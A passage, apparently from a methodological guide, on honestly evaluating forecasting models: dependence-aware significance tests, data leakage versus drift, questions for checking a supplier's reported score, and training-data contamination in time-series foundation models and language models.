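The weakest assumption is that the blocks are independent, because neighbouring two-hour blocks often come from the same voyage, in similar weather. Suppose each group of four blocks acted as one, leaving 25 independent blocks. If the analyst counts only which model won each block, a model could easily win 62% of the 25 by chance, but a 77% share would still be convincing. The analyst can check the autocorrelation of the block averages and lengthen the blocks if it is high.

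The published figures for XGBoost tuned on the five contiguous blocks are also inconsistent. With blocks of equal size, the average difference should equal the difference between the two models' mean squared errors, as it does for the random forest with GPS speed. For XGBoost, the RMSEs imply a difference of about 21,800, but the table of tests gives 9,921. Ridge beats XGBoost on either figure, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

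#### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the best-known test for comparing forecasts in 1995. It divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the autocorrelation. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses this version:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

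Here $\bar d$ is the average of the $n$ differences, $\hat\gamma_0$ is their variance and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their autocovariance at lag $k$. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts made $h$ steps ahead are unrelated once they are $h$ or more steps apart, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose 100 differences between three-day forecasts average 0.30, with a variance of 1.0 and autocovariances of 0.6 and 0.3 at the first two lags. If the analyst ignores the autocovariances, the statistic is 3.0 and the result looks conclusive. Including them lowers the statistic to 1.8, which is no longer significant.

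Short test periods need a further correction, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares it with Student's t distribution, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In the example this changes little. For 12-month forecasts over 60 months, the factor is 0.81, so a statistic of 2.2 shrinks to 1.8. The estimated variance in the formula can even come out negative, leaving no usable statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens often with multi-step forecasts and few observations. Other variance estimators are always positive, but the choice of estimator can change the result.

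The test assumes that $d_t$ is stationary and that its autocorrelation dies out fairly quickly. Simple baselines can violate the second assumption. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compare an autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. When inflation stays above or below 2% for years, the constant forecast errs in the same direction throughout, and $d_t$ is strongly autocorrelated. The test found no significant difference, even at short horizons where the constant forecast was less accurate. A model's advantage over a poor baseline can therefore be harder to detect than its advantage over a good one. With still stronger autocorrelation, the test instead often reports differences that do not exist.

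Averaging before testing reduces these problems. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends two options, one of which is to combine the errors for all hours of a day into one daily value before testing. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages the differences over each month and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the monthly series, which has little autocorrelation left. This leaves a small sample, since a year of daily forecasts becomes 12 values.

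In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold objects to the common use of the test to compare models. He writes that he and Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts, and that there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models using the full sample. He also largely rejects the idea that holding out data protects well against overfitting. His argument is strongest for small statistical models. Full-sample methods such as information criteria usually penalise a model for its number of parameters, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that this number is a poor guide to the complexity of a machine-learning model.

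Neither test, as described here, accounts for randomness in training. In the advertising study, resampling blocks of the test data gave intervals that excluded zero for 43 of 48 corrections. But for 20 of those 43, the effect was within the variation from retraining with different random seeds. Analysts should train neural networks several times before trusting a small difference.

### How much results vary between origins

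The advertising data cover ten days in October 2014, and the study uses two forecast origins one day apart. Each model trains on five days and predicts the next four. The table shows how much higher logistic regression's AUC was under the random split than on each later day.

| Test day | Trained on 21–25 October | Trained on 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 0.0135 | not tested |
| 27 October | 0.0071 | −0.0002 |
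| 28 October | −0.0042 | −0.0062 |
| 29 October | 0.0103 | 0.0087 |
| 30 October | not tested | 0.0178 |

Someone who tested only the day after training would find a clear overstatement at the first origin and none at the second.

Training size may explain part of the overstatement at the first origin. The random split trained on 4.00 million adverts, compared with 3.34 million at the first origin and 3.95 million at the second. But the effect was probably modest, because the models from the second origin had an AUC only 0.001 to 0.005 higher on 28 and 29 October, the days the study tested in full from both origins. Those models had 18% more training data, and their data ended a day later.

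The choice of test day seems to matter more than the choice of origin. For logistic regression, the two origins agree to within 0.002 on each of those two days, and their four-day averages are similar (0.007 and 0.005). This is weak evidence about other periods, because the origins share four of their five training days and three of their four test days. Comparing origins that share no days would require a longer log.

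### Reporting the spread, the worst period and the trend

A report on forecasts over several periods should list the model's score for each period in chronological order, with the baseline's score beside it. Readers can then distinguish a period that was hard to predict, when both errors rise, from a problem with the model, when only the model's error rises.

The average needs a measure of spread. For logistic regression on adverts, the AUC averaged 0.740 over the eight tests, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight would understate the standard error, because the eight tests cover only five different days. With so few periods, printing all the scores is more informative.

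The worst period often matters most to the people who rely on the forecasts. Here it was 30 October, with an AUC of 0.728. The lowest score from 12 months will usually be lower than the lowest from four, so the report should state how many periods were scored. It should also describe what happened in the worst period, since a sensor fault and an ordinary cold spell need different responses.

An average can also hide a trend. Quarterly skills of 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.05 average 0.18, but given the decline, 0.18 is a poor forecast of next quarter's skill. The decline could come from the model's age or from changes in the data that would also affect a new model. Testing models of different ages on the same dates can help distinguish these causes.

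In the advertising study, errors in the predicted probabilities did not grow with the time since training, contrary to expectation. For logistic regression at the first origin, the average gap between predicted and actual click rates was 0.9 percentage points on the first day, 1.2 on the second, 0.8 on the third and 0.6 on the fourth. At the second origin, the gap was largest on the fourth day.

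## Checking a reported score

Suppose a company offers the dam's managers a model that predicts the reservoir's temperature a week ahead, and quotes an R² of 0.97. Even if the managers never see the data, they can learn a lot by asking how the company got that figure.

### Questions for a paper or supplier

| Question | What the answer implies |
|---|---|
| What are the dates of the training and test data? | If some training data come after the test data, the score is at least partly for interpolation. "80:20 split" or "tenfold cross-validation" with no dates usually means shuffled rows. For a pretrained model, the dates of the pretraining data matter too. |
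| What did the split keep together: single readings, windows, days, events or whole units? | The smaller the pieces, the more near-copies of the test data are in training. |
| When does each input arrive? | If an input arrives after the forecast origin, nobody could have made the forecast, whatever the split. |
| What is the horizon, and how often did the testers refit the model? | The score applies only to that horizon and schedule. |
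| How did a simple baseline do on the same test data? | Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the target is easy to predict. |
| How many separate periods or events are in the test, and what was the worst result? | A single period gives no idea of how much the score varies. |
| On which data did someone choose the model, its settings and any alarm threshold? | If it was the test data, the score is probably too high. |
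| How common is the event in the test data, and how common is it in use? | If the two differ, so will the share of alarms that are false. |
| What happened to missing values? | Filled values can make the test easier, or simply wrong. |

Checking the baseline can be enough to judge a reported score. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used station records from Bangladesh to predict whether a month would have high or low rainfall. A baseline that used only how often each station had a wet month at that time of year was 88.4% accurate on later years, and no trained model beat it by more than 0.8 percentage points. Without that baseline, an accuracy of 89% would look impressive.

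Some versions of the same records in circulation have zeros in place of missing days, so 506 station-months with too few readings look like droughts. Their totals average 28.6 mm, compared with a normal 184.7 mm for those stations and months.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns about test sets with an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless records. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless records. About 99% of its alarms are correct if half the test records are attacks, but only about 8% are correct if one record in a thousand is an attack.

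Some of the mistakes a paper admits to inflate its score more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of common mistakes on 2,047 classification datasets, most of them without any time order. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores gave an AUC 0.040 higher, on average, than choosing one at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of that gain is luck in datasets of typical size (some 1,900 rows), and the rest is real because some configurations are better. Scaling the inputs with the mean and spread of the whole dataset changed the AUC by less than 0.005. The choice of scaling can matter far more when the data drift over time, as it did in the solar-flare tests.

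### How often papers use random splits

In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 studies, mostly surveys, of the datasets used to build attack detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. They call random splits of single records and ordinary k-fold cross-validation a recurring weakness. By their count, seven of the 18 studies deal with data splitting explicitly and report it well, eight do so partly or ambiguously, and three not at all.

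These are counts of reviews, so they don't show what share of detection papers use random splits. Kampourakis and colleagues also have thin support for the word "recurring". They cite four of the 18 studies for it, but their own audit lists three of those four as not covering the subject. Readers in this field should still ask how a paper split its data.

### Training a model on date and place alone

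The remaining checks need the data, or a supplier willing to run them. The quickest is to count how many test rows have later rows in the training set. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for data on what people click or buy, automates this kind of audit. The usual split of one dataset, Diginetica, holds out the last action in each sequence but leaves other people's later actions in the training set. The training and test periods overlapped completely, and leakage affected 89% of the test targets.

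A model given only the date and place can show whether such an overlap matters. It has no information about current conditions, so it should learn at most what is normal for that place and season. If it clearly outperforms a seasonal average fitted to the same training rows, it has probably learned about the test days from the training data.

Alve and colleagues ran this check on 618,650 daily records from 35 stations, covering 1948 to 2014. At the end of each day, the models predict whether a station will get at least 1 mm of rain the next day. The seasonal average, which meteorologists call climatology, is how often it rained at that station around that date in the training data. The table gives the AUC for ranking wet days above dry ones.

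| Model | Random split | Trained up to 1999, tested from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| Random forest, date and station only | 0.889 | 0.835 |
| Logistic regression, date and station only | 0.562 | 0.580 |
| Random forest with recent rainfall | 0.883 | 0.879 |

Under the random split, the forest given only the date and station beat the one also given the past week's rainfall. On future years, the date-and-station forest did worse than climatology.

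The forest had learned each day's weather from the other stations. If a test row is for one station on 14 July 1988 and 80% of all rows are used for training, the training set contains that day's outcome for about 27 of the other 34 stations. Rain in Bangladesh usually falls on many stations at once. The forest's trees can split on year, month and day to isolate that date, or a few days around it, and then predict rain if most of the other stations had it. A model trained on data up to 1999 has no such records for a day in 2008.

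To test how much this information helps, Alve and colleagues gave a boosted-tree model the average rainfall at the other stations on the target day, which no forecaster could know in advance. The model's AUC on future years rose from 0.849 to 0.921.

Judged by its lead over climatology, the forest with recent rainfall looked considerably better under the random split than it was on future years. The lead was 0.036 under the random split and 0.020 on the later years. The forest's AUC was nearly the same under both splits, but climatology scored higher on the later years.

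A poor result from an inflexible model doesn't rule out leakage. Logistic regression detected none, because a linear model can neither isolate a date nor represent a rainy season when the month is just a number from 1 to 12. Even a flexible model can miss leakage through other inputs, such as a ship's draft. A good result shows that a model can exploit the overlap, but not how much the supplier's full model did. Some of the forest's fall from 0.889 to 0.835 could also be due to real changes in rainfall between the training and test years.

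Another useful check is whether the supplier's model needs the date and place as direct inputs. When Alve and colleagues removed the station code and year from a boosted-tree model that also used recent rainfall, its skill on future years rose from 0.074 to 0.091. The score compares squared errors in the predicted probabilities with those of climatology.

### Making the split coarser

Another check is to repeat the test, keeping larger and larger groups of rows together when splitting the data. If the score falls steeply, the finer splits were letting the model use training rows closely related to the test rows.

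In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tried to predict how long lines of code survive before someone removes them with their whole file or in a large edit. An early classifier had an AUC of 0.92, which Gurov did not believe. The later models used up to 196 inputs, all known when a programmer added the line. Their score is concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order of survival, so guessing gives 0.5.

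| How the lines were separated | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal event, so that lines deleted together stay together | 0.77 |
| By commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves together | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time, same six months of test data | 0.72 |

The leak came through the outcomes. Of the lines that one commit added and programmers later deleted, two thirds disappeared together in a single commit. One commit often adds lines to several files, so a split by file puts some of them in training and others in the test set. Checking when each input arrives would not have exposed the problem, because no input contained future information.

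Even the figure of 0.72 is high for the forward test. When Gurov repeated the test at five cut-off dates, concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.63. The choice of split mattered much less for small local edits, where concordance fell by only about 0.06 between the file split and the forward test and stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 at all five dates.

Researchers who build detectors for network attacks face a similar problem, because a single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records. Published scores are often close to perfect, and one decision tree reached 100% accuracy under a random split. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) retested such models with whole attack campaigns held out and concluded that improper splits frequently inflate the scores.

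Many public datasets don't record which campaign a row belongs to, so Campos sometimes had to hold out whole days instead. An attack type that occurs on only one day cannot be tested as its own class, because holding out that day leaves no examples to train on. Campos merged some similar types to avoid this, but the held-out day may then contain an attack tool the model has never seen. The model also still trains on campaigns later than the held-out one, so the test does not measure forecasting.

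A score may fall under a coarser split because the finer split leaked or because the coarser split makes the task harder. Gurov got the lowest scores by holding out whole projects, but this measures how well a model works on new projects, which matters only to people who will use it on them. The forward test also changes which lines the model trains on, so the last drop, from 0.75 to 0.72, has more than one possible cause. A score can also stay steady when the splits leak. In the smart-grid data, for example, every split by time leaves the same recording sessions in both the training and test sets.

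When their splits give different results, Hoque and colleagues use the most pessimistic one. That is a sensible default for a buyer, provided the split that produced it resembles the intended use.

### Allowing for smaller training sets

Forward tests often train on less data than cross-validation does, and the smaller training set alone can lower the score. Suppose a record has 6,000 rows. If a forward test divides them into six equal parts and uses an expanding window, its training sets grow from 1,000 to 5,000 rows, while fivefold cross-validation trains on 4,800 every time.

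Roth corrects for this with a shuffled control. The analyst shuffles the rows and repeats the forward test's procedure, with training and test sets of the same sizes. If fivefold cross-validation gives an AUC of 0.90, the shuffled control 0.87 and the forward test 0.82, then 0.03 of the 0.08 drop from cross-validation to the forward test comes from having less training data and 0.05 from respecting time order.

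The table shows the mean difference between the shuffled control and the forward test.

| Datasets | Number | Mean difference in AUC | Datasets where the shuffled control scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | 0.023 | 57% |
| Exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only sound like times, such as hours worked per week | 23 | 0.002 | not reported |

The shuffled control scored higher on only eight of the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the average difference depends heavily on one dataset, which covers credit card fraud. The difference on that dataset was 0.12 for a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 for all 284,000. If the average includes the 0.12, replacing it with 0.013 would lower the average to about 0.015.

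Roth included the exchange rates as a case where time order should not matter, reasoning that an efficient market leaves no pattern to exploit. The near-zero result is good evidence that the method does not create a difference where none exists. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect a real difference, since a model that cannot predict anything has little skill to overstate.

The control cannot reveal a faulty input. If one column contains tomorrow's value, the model does better in both tests, and the difference between the two results may stay near zero. Roth makes the same point about inputs that look ahead and targets computed over overlapping windows.

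Comparing a row-shuffled control with the forward test also cannot separate leakage from drift, because the forward test removes near-copies, later readings and examples of later regimes all at once. Roth attributes the larger differences to drift, but near-copies could produce them too. An analyst can add another control that shuffles long contiguous blocks instead of rows. The difference between the two controls is then mostly due to near-copies. Later readings and new regimes account for most of the remaining difference between the block control and the forward test.

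### Was it leakage or drift?

A buyer needs to know what caused the drop in score because the remedies differ. If the cause was leakage, the original score never measured forecasting skill. If it was drift, the original score may have been fair for its period, and refitting the model more often might recover some of the loss.

One check is to measure drift directly. *SEROA* (2026) tests three models that identify the online service behind encrypted network traffic. Their macro-F1 was above 90% with a random split and about 75% with a split by time. For each service, the study measures how much each input's distribution differs between training and test data, compares the results for the two splits, and concludes that the inputs drifted. Drift is therefore a plausible cause of the lower score, but the comparison does not show how much of the 15-point fall it explains. The measure would also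 miss a change in the relation between inputs and target if the input distributions stayed the same.

Scoring a model on several successive later periods also helps. *Drift Happens* (2026) trains models on data up to a given period, then tests them on held-out data from the training periods and on each later period. The held-out data are a fair reference only if they contain few near-copies of the training data. The decline from one later period to the next is easier to interpret because none of those periods overlaps with training.

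A change in how often the predicted event occurs can look like a loss of skill. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was about 5% higher on the nearest later day than on the random split. Dividing each log loss by that of always predicting the test set's average click rate reduces the difference to about 1.6%. Most of the apparent loss of skill therefore came from a change in the click rate, which made clicks harder to predict.

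### Wording a claim

A correct statement of a score includes the dates, the horizon, the baseline and what the model was allowed to know. For the seven-day reservoir forecasts, it could read:

> We trained the model on ten years of data and tested it on daily forecasts over the following year. Its RMSE seven days ahead was 1.05 °C, compared with 1.40 °C for repeating the last reading. Each forecast used only data available when it was made. We have tested the model on one reservoir and one year.

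If the company had held out random weeks instead, it could still report the result, as long as it described the task:

> The model had an RMSE of 0.6 °C for weeks missing from a ten-year record, with readings available before and after each gap. We have not tested it on a later period.

The rainfall model's AUC of 0.889 is also a legitimate result when properly described. It measures how well a random forest fills in whether it rained at a station on a given day if most other stations' records for that day are available.

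## Testing forecasting models pretrained on many series

Developers train a pretrained forecasting model once, on a large collection of series from many fields. Users can then give it recent readings from a new series, called the context, and get a forecast without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting, and often call the models time-series foundation models. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are well-known examples.

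Splitting a record by date keeps the test period out of the training data for a model fitted only to that record, but with a pretrained model it limits only the context. Suppose the dam's managers test Chronos on the reservoir's temperatures in 2014 and give it only the readings up to each forecast origin. The model's parameters still come from a training collection that may include data from 2014 and later years.

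### Direct and indirect leakage

Leakage is direct if the training collection includes the test series itself, and indirect if it includes related series from the same dates. The reservoir's own record was probably never published, so direct leakage is unlikely. But indirect leakage is possible, because Chronos's training data include ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and may therefore describe the weather that warmed the reservoir in the test weeks.

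Share prices in Germany and the United States fell together in early 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Suppose a model trains on the German DAX index up to the end of 2020, and an analyst then tests it on the American S&P 500 in March 2020. When the context resembles the DAX at the start of the crash, the model can continue it the way the DAX continued, even though no S&P 500 values have leaked. This is still interpolation, but the later training data come from a neighbouring series. The random forest that learned each day's rain in Bangladesh from other stations had the same advantage.

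Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, tested the stock-market example with a small neural network trained from scratch. They used two training sets without the S&P 500. Both included seven other stock indices, one up to December 2019 and the other up to December 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error averaged 190 index points with the later data and 217 without, and the later data helped in eight of ten runs. After that date, the averages were almost equal. The overlapping prices made up less than 1% of the training values.

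All ten runs test the same crash on the same index, so they are limited evidence about other events. The earlier training set had no comparable crash in its share prices, so the other model may have learned something about crashes in general rather than about this one. Training a third model on the crash of 2008 would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that found a larger effect. Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained on other transport series, such as bus and train ridership. The mean absolute error was 248 when those series extended into the test period and 439 when they stopped before it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the target, which is about the most favourable case for indirect leakage.

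### How much of the public data is already used

Meyer and colleagues also traced the data behind 22 pretrained models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6%, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. A fair comparison of two models can use more datasets than this, because it only needs to exclude those that either model trained on.

Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. Elecdemand, for example, is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with the values divided by 1,000. Developers have trained Lag-Llama and Timer on the Australian data, which others have used as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM.

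The study's appendix lists cases in which leakage seems to have inflated scores. It reports that models pretrained on three leaked test sets had a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than the best models without that advantage. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figures may mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. In that case, the errors of the models with leaked data were 32% to 65% lower. On datasets without leakage, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

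Retraining a model without the overlap gives more direct evidence. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced a benchmark with its own training collection and compared the original Moirai with a version retrained on data that exclude the benchmark. The original, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark, did better in most cases, especially at long horizons. Meyer and colleagues put its average advantage at 8, 15 and 29 percentage points for short, medium and long horizons, measured by the average error as a percentage of the true value. Those averages are doubtful because their table gives identical values for two different datasets.

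The remaining entries vary a lot. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle, at the medium horizon, the largest version of Moirai had an error of 33% with leakage and 85% without. For the smallest version, the errors were 75% and 77%. On taxi data at the same horizon, the versions with leakage did worse by 5 to 11 points. The two training collections also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

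### Rain gauges in the Chronos training files

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the advantage without retraining. Some US rain gauges are in the published Chronos training files, while neighbouring gauges from the same national network are not. The researchers took 576-day windows from 2010 to 2014, gave Chronos the first 512 days of each and scored its forecasts for the last 64.

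They checked the training gauges day by day against the files and dropped the one window of 300 that did not match exactly. The 300 comparison windows came from gauges a median of 39 km from the nearest training gauge.

Ordinary error measures were almost useless for comparing versions of Chronos, because about 73% of days were dry and every version's median forecast was nearly always zero. The researchers instead used cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each day's recorded rain, so lower values are better.

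The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos did worse on the gauges it had trained on, with an average loss of 139.7 compared with 134.7 on the others. The training gauges were harder to forecast, partly because they had more rain relative to their usual day-to-day changes. After an adjustment for this, their loss was still 2.3% higher, with a 95% interval from 4.8% lower to 9.6% higher. This interval is consistent with training on a gauge lowering its loss by at most 4.8%, which would mean giving the recorded values about 10% more probability on average.

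Across four sizes of Chronos, this limit was 4.8% to 5.2%, or up to 5.7% if nearby gauges count as one group. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran five models from other families whose published training lists do not include the Chronos training gauges. All five also did worse on those gauges, and comparing Chronos with them gave a limit of 5.8%.

The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. It rules out advantages between about 6% and 11.5% only because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

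#### Why later data are not a clean comparison

Comparing a model's old scores with its scores on data recorded after its release, which cannot have leaked, may seem simpler but can mislead. Yang and colleagues found that the same version of Chronos had a loss of 124.4 on windows starting in June 2024 or later. By this comparison, the model did 11% better on data it could not have seen than on the training gauges.

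The later rain was easier to forecast. A statistic calculated from the rainfall alone, without a model, partly distinguished the two periods. Later data are still the right test of how well Chronos forecasts, but they cannot show how much of an older score came from leakage.

#### How many copies it takes

The researchers then planted windows in a small rainfall collection and continued training six models on it. Each model trained for ten passes through the collection, so a window planted once had 10 exposures and a window planted 32 times had 320. Some planted windows were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends with another series. The table shows the fewest exposures after which forecasts of planted windows had improved detectably more than forecasts of unplanted windows.

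| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, both versions | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | none | none | none |

In the two models scored after every pass, exact copies had no detectable effect after a single exposure. The effect became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and 9 in the smaller TimesFM.

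This helps explain the small advantage on the rain gauges. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of these records about once in unmixed form, and had only about a 1 in 550 chance of using any particular 576-day window exactly. In the planting experiment, by contrast, planted copies made up 19% of the data and were among the last things the models learned. Memorising a series in ordinary pretraining probably takes more repetitions, but nobody has tested this.

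#### How far the result reaches

The limit of 5% to 6% applies to one family of models and one kind of data. Daily rain is erratic, and a more regular series might be easier to memorise. The limit also excludes indirect leakage. The comparison gauges recorded many of the same storms as the training gauges, and the median correlation between a comparison gauge and its best-matching nearby training gauge was 0.63. If training on those storms improved Chronos's forecasts, it improved them for both groups, and the effect cancelled out in the comparison.

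For TimesFM, the near-duplicates and blends are a specific reason to worry about indirect leakage. The Moirai results are harder to reconcile, because the small version memorised nothing after 320 exposures, yet retraining Moirai without the overlap made large differences in the *GIFT-Eval* comparison. The largest were in bigger versions and on other kinds of data, and differences between the two training collections may also have contributed. Until someone repeats the rain-gauge design on traffic or electricity data, it would be wrong to assume either that leakage is harmless or that it accounts for most of a benchmark score.

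### Keeping the test data unseen

There are four main remedies, and they differ most in how well they deal with indirect leakage.

| Remedy | Prevents direct leakage? | Prevents indirect leakage? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training collection with reserved tests | If developers keep to it | No | Restricts training data or relies on disclosure |
| Test data later than every model's training cut-off | Yes | Yes | Each new model shortens the usable period |
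| Live forecasts | Yes | Yes | Results take time |
| Competition with unpublished test data | Yes | Only if the test period is still in the future | Held irregularly |

#### Reserved tests

*GIFT-Eval* provides about 230 billion values for training and reserves 177 million for testing. Reserving test data only helps if developers leave it out of training, and many want to train on all the data they can find.

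*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 tasks, requires developers to report which of its datasets they trained on. The organisers then replace the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. The overlap was 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. When the organisers excluded Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that at least one other model had trained on, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

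They do not count a dataset as leaked if the model trained on it at a different frequency. Meyer and colleagues disagree, and they have the better argument, because a model trained on a city's hourly electricity demand has trained on all the data needed to calculate the city's daily demand.

New datasets, such as the 50 that *It's TIME* (2026) introduces, help for a while, but developers can train later models on them once they are public.

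If developers disclose nothing, an auditor can look for signs of leakage in the model itself. A low error is weak evidence of leakage, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead train the model briefly on the suspect dataset and measure how fast its error falls and how far its parameters move. A model already trained on the data should need less change. Their method did better than ten alternatives on six models, although they had to judge it against the developers' own descriptions of their training data. Yang and colleagues tried only the parameter-movement part, which responded to planted copies but not to the rain-gauge data known to be in the training files. Even a successful audit would not show how much the leakage raised the score.

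#### Data from after the cut-off

Meyer and colleagues recommend starting the test period after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This prevents both kinds of leakage, but it can leave little data for testing. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a November study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, includes Chronos-2, released in October 2025, and Timestral, released on 15 October 2026. By the end of November, a test that is fair to both models can cover at most about six weeks, all from one autumn.

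The researchers in that study note that this part of their test is still not live, because they made the forecasts after the outcomes were known. The outcomes cannot have affected the models' parameters, but in such a test people could still choose settings or dates that give good results. The researchers limited this risk by registering the comparison in advance. They also keep a live log of 96-hour forecasts that start each midnight. A scheduled job makes each forecast a few hours after midnight, when most of the 96 hours are still ahead.

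#### Live benchmarks in 2026

At least three live benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models were running in 2026. *TS-Arena* (2025) accepts a forecast only until the next value of the series is due. It also stores the data as they stood at each forecast origin, so later corrections cannot enter the inputs. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of activity on the software site GitHub, such as new issues and code submissions. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, including weather, rivers, finance and web traffic.

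| Benchmark | Data | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| *TS-Arena* | 186 energy series | Back-test of 2025 |
| *Impermanent* | 400 GitHub repositories | Early snapshot up to 12 February 2026 |
| *LiveHouse-TS* | 17 datasets, 10 of them scored | June 2026, then four weekly rankings |

The *TS-Arena* results published so far come from a back-test rather than live forecasting. Each model entered on its release date, so TiRex, released in May, took part in 3,319 rounds and Chronos-2, released in October, in 1,488. Chronos-2 came first and TiRex second, but their margins of error overlap. Both finished well ahead of a baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier.

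In the early *Impermanent* results, pretrained models took the top four places, ahead of standard statistical methods. These results cover only a few days of hourly forecasts and a few weeks of daily ones.

Wen and colleagues report that Chronos-2 ranked first on three benchmarks with fixed historical data but near the bottom of the pretrained models in their live test, where Moirai-2.0 came first. They conclude that fixed benchmarks do not capture how well models handle change.

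The evidence for that is weak. The ranking used a score for probability forecasts, but Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were among the best by squared error in the same test. TimesFM-2.5 had a worse probability score than a standard statistical model, but it had the best probability score in *Impermanent*, another live benchmark. *LiveHouse-TS* treats a single-value forecast as a probability forecast with no uncertainty, so it would be worth checking how the benchmark collected these models' forecasts. Different models, including Chronos-2, ranked first in the four weekly rankings that followed.

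Live tests also have practical drawbacks. *fev-bench* argues that developers cannot wait months to learn whether a change improved their model, and presents live tests as a complement to fixed ones. Models that join later miss the earlier rounds, so a fair ranking can compare two models only on rounds both entered.

#### Competitions

Competitions such as those on Kaggle keep the test values private, which prevents direct leakage. But if those values come from a past period, a pretrained model may still have trained on related series from the same dates. The M6 competition avoided this by asking for forecasts about financial assets before their prices for the test period existed. Private test data also make it harder to improve a model, because entrants usually see only an overall score and cannot tell which series they forecast badly.

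### Language models and past events

A language model tested on events from before its training cut-off may have seen the answers in its training text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a loan to Kodak, where the training text probably includes the next day's reports that the shares had soared. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, measured the effect on 120 series of Google search activity. The errors of two language models rose by 15% and 12% after their training cut-off in June 2024, while those of two pretrained time-series models rose by less than 2%. The language model Gemini-2.0-Flash had a lower scaled error than TimesFM-2.5 before the cut-off (0.514 against 0.563) but a higher one afterwards (0.594 against 0.573). The small change for the time-series models suggests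 that the later period was not much harder to forecast. Testing only on events after the cut-off avoids the problem, but *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) warns that for trading strategies this period is too short for reliable conclusions. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes older events usable by providing twelve small language models, each trained only on text up to a given year from 2013 to 2024. An analyst can run a rolling-origin test by testing the 2015 model on 2016, the 2016 model on 2017 and so on, though these models are much smaller than the ones most people use.
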